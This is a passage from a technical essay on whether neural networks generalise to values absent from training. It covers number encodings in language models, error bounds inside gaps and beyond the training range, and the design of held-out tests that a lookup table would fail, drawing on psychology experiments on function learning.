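Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that ordinary networks can meet the second condition. Their result covers networks that first multiply the input code by a matrix of adjustable weights and that train by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. The swap must act on the codes as an orthogonal matrix. The first layer's random starting weights must have the same distribution after multiplication by that matrix, as independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero do. They must also be independent of the other starting weights. Any penalty on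 the size of the first-layer weights must be the sum of their squares. Under these conditions, a single trained network may rate YY above YZ by chance, but over many runs the two ratings have the same distribution.

They also give a simpler version for networks trained to a unique best set of weights. It applies less widely than it seems to, because the best set is not unique when an input unit is zero throughout training and there is no penalty on large weights. That unit's weights can then take any value without affecting the error.

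Their experiment used networks with one to three hidden layers and three codes for the letters. With one-hot letters, the networks showed no sign of telling YY from YZ. The same was true of random codes that were orthogonal to one another, even though every unit was active for every letter and every weight received updates. This is because, if the code for Y has a dot product of zero with every code in training, the updates cancel out and the first layer's response to Y never changes. In the third code, each letter switched on three of 26 units and letters could share units, so the swap is not orthogonal and the proof does not apply. These networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, but the ratings fell well short of 1 and 0.

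The same proof applies to graded quantities. Suppose a network with one-hot inputs trains on 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Swapping the units for 4 and 6 leaves the training data unchanged, so the network's answers for 4 and 6 must follow the same distribution, although the correct answers differ. With the tuned units in the first table, the code for 4 overlaps with the code for 3, but the code for 6 does not. Because an orthogonal matrix preserves every dot product, none can swap the codes for 4 and 6 while leaving the training codes unchanged.

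The proof therefore does not apply if the network's code gives unseen values different overlaps with the training values, as tuned units do. It also does not apply if the training data include an otherwise unseen value in another role, since even one word containing Y breaks the symmetry between Y and Z, or if the architecture ties the weights of seen and unseen units together, as convolution does.

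Networks can fail to generalise even when the proof does not apply. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, trained networks to decide whether two strings of binary digits were equal. The strings were random and left no digit constant, so no input unit was silent throughout training. Plain networks still scored between 45% and 61% on new pairs in most set-ups, where guessing gives 50%. Training on 95% of the data raised this only to 68%. Kopparti and Weyde then added units that computed the absolute difference between corresponding digits. Networks scored 61% to 73% in most set-ups when these units fed into the first hidden layer alongside the inputs, and about 100% when they were placed alongside the first hidden layer and fed into the layer after it.

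### Continuous codes for numbers in text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Each token is one-hot encoded at the input and has its own list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding. If 345 and 346 are separate tokens, nothing in the input shows that they are consecutive numbers, and any order among their embeddings has to come from training.

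*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) replaces every number with the same placeholder token and multiplies the token's embedding by the number's value. The embedding for 4 therefore points in the same direction as the embedding for 2 and is twice as long. A separate output unit predicts the number directly, and training penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the correct value.

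They compared xVal with four codes that write numbers as tokens, from one token per digit to one token for each of 28,800 possible numbers. In one test, small language models had to infer the settings of simulated planetary orbits. The simulation's time step was always 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 in training, and the models were tested on steps in between. The mean squared error was 0.0013 for xVal and between 0.0047 and 0.0104 for the token codes. If the test values were spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, a lookup table that returned the nearest training value would score about 0.005, which is much worse than xVal but almost as good as the best token code. All the token codes except the digit-by-digit one produced only time steps that had appeared in training. As with Marcus's last output unit, training on the time step had only taught the output for 0.4 to stay off.

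The orbit test held values out of the answers, whereas in another experiment Golkar and colleagues held them out of the input as well. Models had to look up a number in a short written list and copy it. The numbers ran from −3 to 3, and none between 0.3 and 0.5 appeared in training. On that missing range, xVal's error rose only from 0.003 to 0.0035, while the error of the code with one token per number rose from 0.007 to 0.09. But xVal copied only 6% of familiar values and 1.5% of missing ones correctly to three significant figures, compared with 99.9% and 34.5% for the code with one token per number. That code may have copied some unseen tokens correctly because these models used the same weights to read a token in and to write it out.

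These results are now dated and come from models with about 43 million weights. Later work has mostly looked for more exact encodings. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) identifies a basic limit of xVal. This encoding stores a number's value in the length of a vector, but language models rescale their vectors between layers, which interferes with it. Inputs to xVal must therefore stay between −5 and 5, which crowds large and small numbers together.

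A sinusoidal code by Zhou and colleagues avoids this, because a sine and cosine pair always has the same length. It also makes addition simple, because the angles add. With a period of ten, 3 is at 108° and 4 is at 144°, which sum to 252°, the angle for 7. But Kreitner and colleagues prove that to multiply, a network would in effect have to recover the digits, multiply them and encode the result again. In their experiments, small models with this code learned to add but struggled to multiply and divide.

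The BitTokens encoding presents each number as the 64 binary digits that computers use to store it, with one input per digit, followed by the digits of its reciprocal. Small language models using this encoding learned to compare, add, multiply and divide almost perfectly. However, the test problems came from the same dense sampling of numbers as the training problems, so the scores don't measure how the models handle a range of values missing from training.

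A binary encoding may make it harder to generalise to unseen values. Binary 7 is 0111 and binary 8 is 1000, so these neighbours differ in every digit, and Kreitner and colleagues acknowledge that their code, BitTokens, is not strictly continuous. BitTokens represents a digit 0 as −1, so no input is zero. But a digit that stayed at −1 throughout training would act as a constant, and the network could not learn what a 1 in that position meant.

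Most current language models still represent numbers as tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while OpenAI's recent open models and newer versions of Llama have a token for every number of up to three digits. The paper cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave consistently better arithmetic. They also let a model write an unseen number by recombining familiar symbols, as the digit-by-digit code did in the orbit test. Whether the model treats that number as lying between its neighbours depends on the representation it learns in its later layers.

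## What networks compute between and beyond their training values

An ordered code does not determine a network's output at a held-out value. Infinitely many functions give the correct outputs at radii of 12 and 13 pixels, and they can differ at every radius in between. Training selects one of them. How far that function can deviate from the correct outputs inside a gap depends on the gap's width and on how steeply the function can change.

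### How wrong a smooth function can be inside a gap

Let *f*(*x*) be the correct answer at value *x* and *h*(*x*) the network's answer. Suppose that they agree at two neighbouring training values, *a* and *b*, separated by a gap of width *g* = *b* − *a*, and that *f* changes by at most *L* per unit of *x* and *h* by at most *L*′.

The error at *a* is zero. Moving from *a* to *x* changes *f* by at most *L*(*x* − *a*) and *h* by at most *L*′(*x* − *a*), so the error at *x* is at most (*L* + *L*′)(*x* − *a*). Starting from *b* instead gives a limit of (*L* + *L*′)(*b* − *x*). Both limits hold, and the distance to the nearer training value is never more than half the gap, so

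|*h*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ (*L* + *L*′)·*g*/2.

If the network is already off by up to ε at the training values, ε must be added to the right-hand side.

For the circle generators, the correct radius is the requested radius, so *L* = 1. If the drawn radius changes by at most 2 pixels for each requested pixel, the bound is 1.5 pixels between 12 and 13, and 13.5 pixels between 8 and 17. The bound is loose because it allows for *f* and *h* moving in opposite directions, whereas here *f* only rises. The true worst cases are half as large, at 0.75 and 6.75 pixels.

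The bound doesn't rely on any facts about circles or how the network works, so almost any smooth system will have a small error if the gap is narrow enough. A hard lookup table jumps from one answer to the next, so it has no finite *L*′, but its error is only the change in *f* between the input and the nearest training value, which is at most *L*·*g*/2. For a one-pixel gap, that is half a pixel, which is a tighter bound than the smooth network's. We should therefore expect a small error in a narrow gap whether or not the network has learned a rule.

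Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, derive bounds of this kind for learning in general. Most theory assumes that training and new examples come from the same probability distribution, an assumption they say nobody can verify even in principle. Their bounds instead add to the training error a term that measures how much the new examples differ from the training examples.

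One of their results bounds the error of the smallest function that fits the training data exactly, with size measured by a norm. The function's mean squared error on new data is at most *D*² times the increase in squared norm needed to fit the new data as well. For a single new point, *D* is the largest value that a function of norm 1 can take there if it is zero at every training point.

For one graded quantity, suppose the squared norm is the squared slope, added up over the whole range. The function with the smallest norm that fits the training data then joins neighbouring points with straight lines and stays flat beyond the last one. Inside a gap of width *g*, the function that rises highest for its norm is a tent, with its peak at the new point and zero at both ends. At the midpoint this gives *D*² = *g*/4, which is 0.25 for the gap from 12 to 13 and 2.25 for the gap from 8 to 17. Beyond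 the last training value, the function does not have to return to zero, so *D*² equals the distance from that value. If training stops at a radius of 20 pixels, *D*² is 5 at a radius of 25.

Raginsky and Recht also show that one cannot improve the bound without more information. For any permitted size, some function of that size fits the training data perfectly and comes arbitrarily close to the worst case. One cannot rule that function out from the training data alone, so any guarantee at a held-out value depends on an assumption about how large or how steep the true function is.

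### Beyond the last training value

Outside the training range, no second neighbour limits the error, so the answer depends much more on the design of the network. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With one input and one layer of such units, a network computes

*h*(*x*) = *c* + Σ *a*ᵢ·max(0, *w*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ).

Each unit bends the graph at one point, *x* = −*b*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ. Past the last bend, every unit is either off or changing at a constant rate, so the graph is a straight line.

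This argument does not establish where the last bend lies. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the output of a trained ReLU network straightens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Their theorem covers an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in infinitely small steps. Along any straight line outward from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* at distance *t*. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output outside the training range.

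The networks accordingly failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Suppose a network learns the area of a circle, π*r*², from radii of 5 to 20 pixels, and continues in a straight line at the slope the curve has at 20. Its answer is 4% too small at 25 pixels and 25% too small at 40. Giving the network *r*² as its input would avoid this error, because the area is a linear function of *r*². Xu and colleagues generally recommend building the nonlinear part of a task into the inputs or the architecture. They use the same idea to explain why graph neural networks, which pass information between linked points, can find shortest paths in graphs unlike those they trained on.

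Even for a linear target, the theorem guarantees correct extrapolation only if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, or allowed only positive values for some inputs, networks extrapolated badly even on linear functions. Marcus's networks had the same problem with the last binary digit, which was constant in training. With just one input, training on a positive value and its negative is enough in theory. Radii are all positive, but designers can subtract the average of 12.5 pixels from both the requested and the drawn radii, so that the training values run from −7.5 to 7.5.

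The networks extrapolate in straight lines because they use ReLUs. Networks whose units have an S-shaped response extrapolated S-shaped functions well if the training range was wide enough. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratics only when they had two layers, because repeated squaring in a four-layer network produces higher powers.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that when networks take high-dimensional inputs, such as pictures, their answers often drift instead towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant was usually close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input, which is the average of the training answers for a network trained on squared error and the frequency of each class for a classifier.

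They saw this drift across eight datasets, including photographs, pictures of skin lesions and product reviews. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. They also looked for the cause inside the networks. In the later layers, the weights respond mainly to the few directions of activity that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity that lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it. Eventually the output depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. The biases by themselves give roughly the best constant answer.

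The pattern has exceptions. Pictures altered to fool a classifier moved its answers further from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blur moved the estimates toward the constant, but speckled noise raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

A single linear unit can both grow along a straight line and drift towards a constant, depending on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. Let *h*(*x*) = *c* + *w*·*x*, with weights that start at zero, so that training makes *w* a combination of the training inputs. If a new input points in the same direction as a training input but is ten times as long, *w*·*x* is also ten times as large. If the new input is at a right angle to every training input, *w*·*x* is zero and the output is *c*. Xu and colleagues made inputs larger, whereas Kang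 and colleagues used rotated digits and noisy photographs, which differ from the training inputs mainly in kind. The two findings are also compatible because a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero, and the slope in Xu's theorem may differ from one direction to another.

The expected pattern therefore depends on how a graded quantity enters the network. A radius of 200, given as a single number, lies far out along a ray. A picture of a very large circle has pixels no brighter than those in the training pictures, but arranged in an unfamiliar way, so a drift towards a constant seems more likely. Many current networks also rescale their activity between layers, which keeps a large input from producing ever larger activity. Xu's theorem does not cover these networks. Kang's team found similar internal changes with and without such rescaling.

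The drift toward the training average can also look like interpolation. If a network is trained to estimate the radii of circles from 5 to 20 pixels, leaving out 9 to 16, the average training radius is 12.5 pixels, the same as it would be without the gap. A network that returned this average for any unfamiliar picture would be exactly right about a 12.5-pixel circle and 2.5 pixels off for a 10-pixel one.

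A regression tree, an older alternative to a network, divides its inputs into regions and returns the average training answer for each region. Past the last division, it returns the same average for every input. On the circles this would be a radius near 20, not 12.5. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, had to add a separate curve-fitting model to each region to get answers outside the range of the training answers.

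### When a feature never changes during training

Some features have only two values, and the training data may contain only one of them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which function a network learns in that case. They write the two values as +1 and −1. Every function of such variables can be written as a weighted sum of products of the variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product.

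Take two variables and let the correct answer be *x*₁*x*₂, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Suppose that *x*₁ = 1 in every training example. Any function of the two variables has the form

*h* = α + β*x*₁ + γ*x*₂ + δ*x*₁*x*₂.

With *x*₁ = 1, this becomes (α + β) + (γ + δ)*x*₂, so the function fits the training data whenever α + β = 0 and γ + δ = 1. The correct function has δ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The lowest-degree solution has δ = 0, which makes γ = 1. Keeping β, the other degree-one coefficient, as small as possible makes it 0, so α = 0 too. The result is *h* = *x*₂, which is correct when *x*₁ = 1 but wrong when *x*₁ = −1.

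If the training data lack only the combination (−1, −1), the task becomes recombination, and the lowest-degree solution is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. The table compares the two cases, and asterisks mark answers for inputs absent from training.

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Correct answer | Lowest-degree answer if *x*₁ is always 1 | Lowest-degree answer if only (−1, −1) is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
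| 1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 1* | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −1* | −3* |

The −3 is easier to understand if we treat the number of −1s in the input as a graded quantity, *n*. Training covers *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, where the answers are 1 and −1. The lowest-degree solution is the straight line 1 − 2*n*, which gives −3 at *n* = 2, where the correct answer is 1. Abbe and colleagues prove that the error can become very large in larger versions of this task. If the correct answer is the product of ten variables and training inputs contain at most five −1s, the lowest-degree solution has a mean squared error above 15,000, even though every correct answer is 1 or −1.

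The reason training favours such solutions is clearest in a random-features model, whose first layer keeps its random weights while only the output weights change. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest ones that fit the training data. When a typical random unit is written as a sum of products of its *d* inputs, any given product of *k* inputs has a squared coefficient of about 1/*d*ᵏ. For 15 inputs, that is about 1/15 for a single input and 1/225 for a pair. Longer products need larger output weights, so the solution with the smallest weights contains them only where they are needed to fit the training data.

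Abbe and colleagues give a different explanation for some networks of linear units. A variable that is always 1 has the same effect as a bias. If all the weights start small, the bias in the last layer changes fastest and accounts for the constant part of the answer before the weights on the fixed variable have grown. These weights receive updates, unlike those from the silent digit in Marcus's task, but the network still learns almost nothing about the variable.

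In experiments with 15 variables, Transformers in which every input position could use every other position came very close to the lowest-degree solution. Ordinary multilayer networks had a weaker bias toward low degree. The bias sometimes faded in Transformers whose positions could use only earlier positions, as in most language models.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to graded quantities. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) examined variables with more than two values in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*. Random-features models still learned the lowest-degree solution when the values were encoded as points evenly spaced around a circle, as in a sinusoidal code that repeats after the last value. The simplest case is +1 and −1, which are opposite points on the circle. But when the values were encoded as plain integers, neither random-features models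 nor Transformers reliably learned the lowest-degree solution.

### Does a new picture ever lie between old ones?

If interpolation means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, networks almost never interpolate on whole images. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, a training set needs roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points before its hull is likely to contain a new one. For 100 dimensions, that is about eleven trillion points.

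Pictures may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Balestriero and colleagues tested points along a single curve that wound through many dimensions. The number of training points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

Balestriero's team also found that most test pictures fell outside the hull of the training pictures when 20 or more numbers from inside a network described each picture. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept some of the 512 numbers in one of its inner layers. With 10 numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 only 1%. Such networks classify new pictures well, so the team concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to performance.

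Other papers had reached similar conclusions about the geometry. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that data that vary in many independent ways require extrapolation in this sense, even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds significant extrapolation in image classification with just 64 features, though its extent is limited.

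*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* argues that these hulls are in the wrong space. Even with a single graded quantity, a value between two training values can look like extrapolation once it is encoded. In a sinusoidal code that repeats after ten steps, 3 is (−0.31, 0.95) and 5 is (−1, 0). The hull of these two points is the straight segment between them, whose midpoint is (−0.65, 0.48). The code for 4 is (−0.81, 0.59), which lies on the unit circle, outside the hull. The paper makes the same point with two tuned units.

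To find a more suitable space, the paper used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a few units and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of some small image classifiers, and the reconstructions were fed back to the classifiers. Four to eight dimensions were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy about the same, and in those dimensions nearly all the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures.

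Balestriero's team had anticipated this sort of reply. They used eight popular methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to lie between others. An autoencoder might create the same illusion, although it did preserve what these classifiers needed to work.

More informative, I think, is a comparison the paper made in 16 dimensions, where about half the test pictures lay inside the hull.

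Distance from the nearest training picture predicted whether a classifier would be right, while knowing whether the picture lay inside the convex hull of the training data added little reliable information. A picture inside the hull but far from any training picture was more likely to be misclassified than one just outside the hull with a close neighbour. This agrees with the gap bound, which limits the error according to the distance to the nearest training value. Both sides of the debate agree that the hull is a poor guide to performance. Their experiments used image classifiers that are now several years old, but the geometry does not depend on the age of the network.

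Holding out a value on one known dimension avoids the dispute, because the hull is then just the range. Changing the scale does not affect whether a value is inside that range, as long as the new scale preserves order. A radius of 12.5 pixels lies between 8 and 17 whether one measures radius, area or the logarithm of either. But distances depend on the scale. For a radius of 13 pixels, the nearer training value is 17 by radius but 8 by area, since 169 is closer to 64 than to 289. An experimenter therefore has to state the scale before calling one training value the nearest. The other properties of the picture should also stay within their training ranges, or a failure may have nothing to do with radius.

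### Trained networks as sums over their examples

Another line of theory describes a trained network's answer in terms of its training examples. Each small step of gradient descent changes the answer at a new input *x* by

−η·Σₙ *e*ₙ·*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ),

where *e*ₙ is the current error on training example *x*ₙ, η sets the step size, and the kernel *K* measures similarity. To compute *K*, one takes each weight in the network, works out how much a slight change in it would alter the answer at *x* and at *x*ₙ, multiplies the two effects, and adds up the products over all the weights. For a single linear unit, *K* is the dot product of the two codes.

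Adding up all the steps gives a formula that Domingos published in 2020. In this formula, the final answer is the initial answer plus a sum over the training examples, each weighted by the network's errors on it during training and by its similarity to *x*. The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps on the full training set. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends it to the methods developers use, which take larger steps on random batches of examples. The extended version holds for the average answer over many training runs, apart from an error proportional to the step size. The proof assumes smooth units, so it does not cover ReLUs.

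The paper describes prediction as retrieval from a memory of training examples, but its formula also holds for networks that have learned a rule. The formula therefore cannot be used to tell whether a given network has learned a rule or memorised cases. For example, it applies to a network with one input and one weight, which can learn to copy any number. There *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ) = *x*·*x*ₙ, and the sum over examples reduces to a single weight times *x*. Trained on numbers from 1 to 7, this network copies 8 or 8,000 correctly. A soft lookup table, which the paper's description brings to mind, could not do this because its output can never exceed its largest stored answer. The terms in Domingos's formula can be negative and can add up to any total.

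It is more useful for locating failures. The paper shows that the error left after training lies mostly in the null space of the kernel, the parts of the correct function that the kernel maps to zero. In Marcus's task, for example, the codes for 6 and 7 have the same dot product with every training code, so each training step changes the answers for both by the same amount.

In an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights, *K* stays fixed, so one can calculate the answer at a held-out value without training the network. In networks of ordinary size, *K* changes during training, and they usually perform better than their fixed-kernel versions. Raginsky and Recht's bounds present a similar difficulty, because one has to choose their norm in advance, while a network learns its measure of similarity during training. To find out how a network of ordinary size fills a gap of nine pixels,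 one still has to train it and test it there.

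## Designing a test that a lookup table fails

A network's error at a held-out value must be smaller than a lookup table's to count as evidence that the network has generalised. Experimenters can work out the table's answer before training the network, because they need only the training values and their answers.

### Three rivals and their predictions

Call the training values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and their correct answers *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. For a new value *x*, a hard lookup table returns

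*h*(*x*) = *y*ₖ, where *x*ₖ is the training value closest to *x*.

A soft lookup table with Gaussian weights, which follow a bell curve, returns

*s*(*x*) = Σₙ *w*ₙ*y*ₙ / Σₙ *w*ₙ, where *w*ₙ = exp(−(*x* − *x*ₙ)²/2σ²).

The width σ sets how quickly a stored value loses influence with distance. At a distance of σ it has 61% of its maximum weight, and at 3σ about 1%.

The third rival is straight-line interpolation, which takes the training values *a* and *b* on either side of *x* and reads the answer off the line between them:

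*ℓ*(*x*) = *y*ₐ + (*y*_b − *y*ₐ)·(*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

Outside the training range, a lookup table with linear extrapolation extends the line through the two outermost training points. Unlike a list of memorised answers, it uses the order and spacing of the feature values, but its only information about the function comes from two stored cases.

Suppose the function is *x*² and the training values are 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. The table gives each rival's answers, with σ = 1 for the soft lookup table.

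| Held-out value | Correct answer | Hard lookup table | Soft lookup table | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 or 36 | 20.4 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 36 | 38.2 | 28 |
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 62.8 | 94 |

At 3, the soft table gives a weight of 0.607 to the stored value 2, 0.135 to 1, 0.011 each to 0 and 6, and almost nothing to 7 and 8. Dividing the sum of the weighted answers, 2.98, by the sum of the weights, 0.764, gives 3.9. Most of the weight falls on 2, so the soft table does little better than the hard one. At 4, halfway across the gap, the soft table and the straight line nearly agree, so an experimenter who tested only midpoints could not tell them apart.

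The soft table's answers also depend on σ. With σ = 1.8, it gives 9.2 at 3, which is closer to the correct answer than the straight line's value. But it gives 37.1 at 5, where the correct answer is 25, and 52.2 at 8, although the correct answer of 64 is stored in the table. Experimenters should therefore choose the width that best reproduces the training answers, without looking at the held-out ones, and should test several values in each gap. Even with σ = 1, the table returns only 56.6 at 8. Reproducing the training answers closely requires a much narrower width, which makes the soft table behave almost exactly like a hard one. With σ = 0.5, it returns 62.2 at 8 and 3.99 at 3.

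No width helps at 10. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get shares *p*ₙ, which are positive and add up to 1. If *M* is the largest stored answer, then

*s*(*x*) = Σₙ *p*ₙ*y*ₙ ≤ Σₙ *p*ₙ*M* = *M*.

The same argument with the smallest stored answer gives a lower limit. A soft table with positive weights therefore always stays within the range of its stored answers, which here is 0 to 64. Far outside the training range, its output approaches the answer stored for the nearest training value. With σ = 1, the weight of 8 is 12 times the weight of 7 when *x* is 10, and about 1,800 times when *x* is 15. If the stored answers are pictures, these limits apply to every pixel. The average of an 8-pixel disc and a 17-pixel disc is a small disc with a paler ring around it, rather than a disc of intermediate size.

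### How psychologists tested people

Psychologists have had to make the same distinction in people. In a function-learning experiment, participants see pairs of amounts that follow a hidden function and later predict one amount from the other. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) asked whether participants store the pairs or learn a rule.

In the experiment, 108 students learned to predict how much arousal a dose of an unknown substance would cause. A bar on a screen, marked from 0 to 100, showed the dose. Students filled in a second bar, marked from 0 to 250, to predict the arousal, and then saw the correct level. The 200 training trials used only doses between 30 and 70. The arousal *y* depended on the dose *x* through a straight line, *y* = 2.2*x* + 30, for a third of the students, an exponential curve that levelled off for another third, and a quadratic, *y* = 210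 − (*x* − 50)²/12, for the rest. Some students saw 8 different doses many times each, while others saw 20 or 50 different doses less often. The test then used 45 new doses without feedback, 15 inside the training range, 15 below it and 15 above it.

Inside the range, predictions were off by 3.2 units on average, compared with 2.4 at the end of training. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because a hard lookup table, which gives the stored answer for the nearest training dose, would have done about as well. With the straight-line function and only 8 training doses, the 15 test doses inside the range were on average 1.5 units from the nearest training dose. The line's slope was 2.2, so a table that stored all 8 answers perfectly would have been off by 1.5 × 2.2 = 3.3 units on average.

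The doses outside the range were far more informative. For the quadratic, every training answer was between about 177 and 210, while the correct answer at doses of 1 and 99 was about 10. Of the 36 students who learned this function, 29 gave answers well below the trained ones at both ends. Their average predictions reached 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end. A straight line continuing from the edge of the training range at the curve's slope there would reach 80. Five other students extrapolated only at the low end. The last two gave flat runs of answers they had already learned, as a hard lookup table would. DeLosh and colleagues point out that nobody could have seen these differences from the training trials or the doses inside the range.

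They then compared four models with the students' answers. Each model had two or three adjustable settings, which they fixed using the last 50 training trials so that the test answers could not influence them. One was an associative model of the soft-table kind. A dose activates input units tuned to similar doses, learned links pass this activity to units for the possible responses, and the model outputs the average of those responses, weighted by their activity. Learning a response also strengthens the responses next to it, so the average can drift slightly past the trained answers. DeLosh and colleagues varied the width setting over a thousandfold range, but the model never extrapolated nearly as far as the students did.

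Two models that learned an explicit formula did not reproduce the students' errors. Outside the training range, the students' answers were too low for the straight line and too high for the quadratic. One model continued both functions exactly, and the other deviated from them, but not in the same directions as the students.

A hybrid, the extrapolation-association model (EXAM), fitted best. It stores associations as the associative model does, but answers by a rule. It finds the stored dose most similar to the new one, calculates a slope from the recalled answers for the stored doses on either side, and follows that slope to the new dose. With perfect memory, it gives 11 at 3 and 94 at 10 in the *x*² example. EXAM can also produce the low answers for the straight line, because it learns the doses at the ends of the training range less well, which flattens the slope there. It did so only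 with slow learning and broad similarity, and it still fitted the students' answers less well below the training range.

EXAM continued to do well in the stricter comparisons in McDaniel and Busemeyer's *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* (2005). But Said and Fischer, in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, argue that although accurate extrapolation requires a rule, poor extrapolation does not prove that someone has failed to learn one. In their first experiment, more than a third of the participants whom poor extrapolation would have classed as learning from examples showed signs of rule learning. Seow reports preliminary evidence that some people discover a rule suddenly, which EXAM's gradual learning does not predict. A group of sudden learners can also produce a smooth average curve that describes none of them.

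Another difficulty is that subjects can learn from the test itself. In *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, Livesey and McLaren (2009) trained people to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, then tested them on 15 hues over a wider range. People who judge by similarity to the training colours should do best near those colours and worse further out, as pigeons do, while people who have learned the rule "yellower means left" should do at least as well at the extremes. Early in the test, accuracy peaked close to the training colours. By the end, it kept rising with distance from them, although nobody had received any feedback. Livesey and McLaren think that seeing the wider range helped people find the rule. A network with fixed weights cannot learn from a test in this way, but its developers can if they adjust its settings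 after seeing the held-out scores.

### Taking a value out of training

A held-out value must be absent from everything the network learns from, but it can leak in many ways. Developers often enlarge a picture dataset by randomly rescaling the pictures. Rescaling by up to 10% turns a 10-pixel circle into circles of 9 to 11 pixels, which may include the held-out size. If the held-out value is a radius of 12 pixels, a label that gives a diameter of 24 pixels also leaks it. So can the examples that developers use to decide when to stop training, if they contain the held-out value.

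Many networks are also pretrained on other data, which may include the held-out value. Byun (1995), in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that human participants tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after learning the training function very well. A pretrained network that answers correctly at a held-out value may likewise be using something it learned earlier. To check this, experimenters need to search the pretraining data or train a network from random weights, but outsiders can do neither for most commercial language models.

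Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided the problem by listing every arithmetic program with up to six operations in a small programming language, which came to millions of programs. They trained transformers to write a program from 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. Programs that look different can compute the same function, as *x* + *x* and 2 × *x* do, so they also checked which programs gave identical outputs. Because they knew the whole training set, they could measure each test program's distance from it. Training on the inner 80% of the space and testing on the outer 20% cut performance by over 30% when the outer programs had unfamiliar structures. Programs don't vary along a single scale, but the same approach works for circles or speeds.

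Once the value is completely removed from the training set, the effect depends on which other values are removed with it. The table shows three ways of removing radii from a training set whose radii range from 5 to 20 pixels.

| Removal | Missing radii | Gap width | Largest error of a hard lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interspersed | Even radii from 6 to 18 | 2 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Band | 9 to 16 | 9 pixels | 4 pixels |
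| Edge | 16 to 20 | No upper neighbour | 5 pixels |

Interspersed removal tests the whole range at once, so one odd region cannot decide the result, but its gaps are narrow. Removing a band leaves a gap wide enough to make a hard lookup table fail, but only in one part of the range. A sound test of interpolation therefore uses bands of several widths in several places. Removing an edge tests extrapolation. Success at this is strong evidence against both kinds of table, though failure does not prove that the network uses one.

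Varying the gap's width is useful because the errors of a hard table and a straight line grow at different rates. In the *x*² example, the test value can be 4 and the nearest training values 3 and 5, then 2 and 6, then 1 and 7. A hard table has two equally near neighbours, and its average error over both is 8, then 16, then 24, in proportion to the gap. The straight line is off by 1, 4 and 9, in proportion to the square of the gap. A network that had learned to square would be equally accurate each time. Widening a gap also removes training examples, so experimenters should add more examples of the remaining values to keep the total constant.

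The target should also be a nonlinear function of the radius. Drawing a circle of the requested radius is a linear task, so linear interpolation between 8 and 17 pixels gives the exact answer throughout the gap. If the network had to output the circle's area instead, linear interpolation would give an answer 13% too large at 12.5 pixels. The network must not receive the squared radius as input, because that would make the task linear again.

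### Scoring, seeds and a scrambled control

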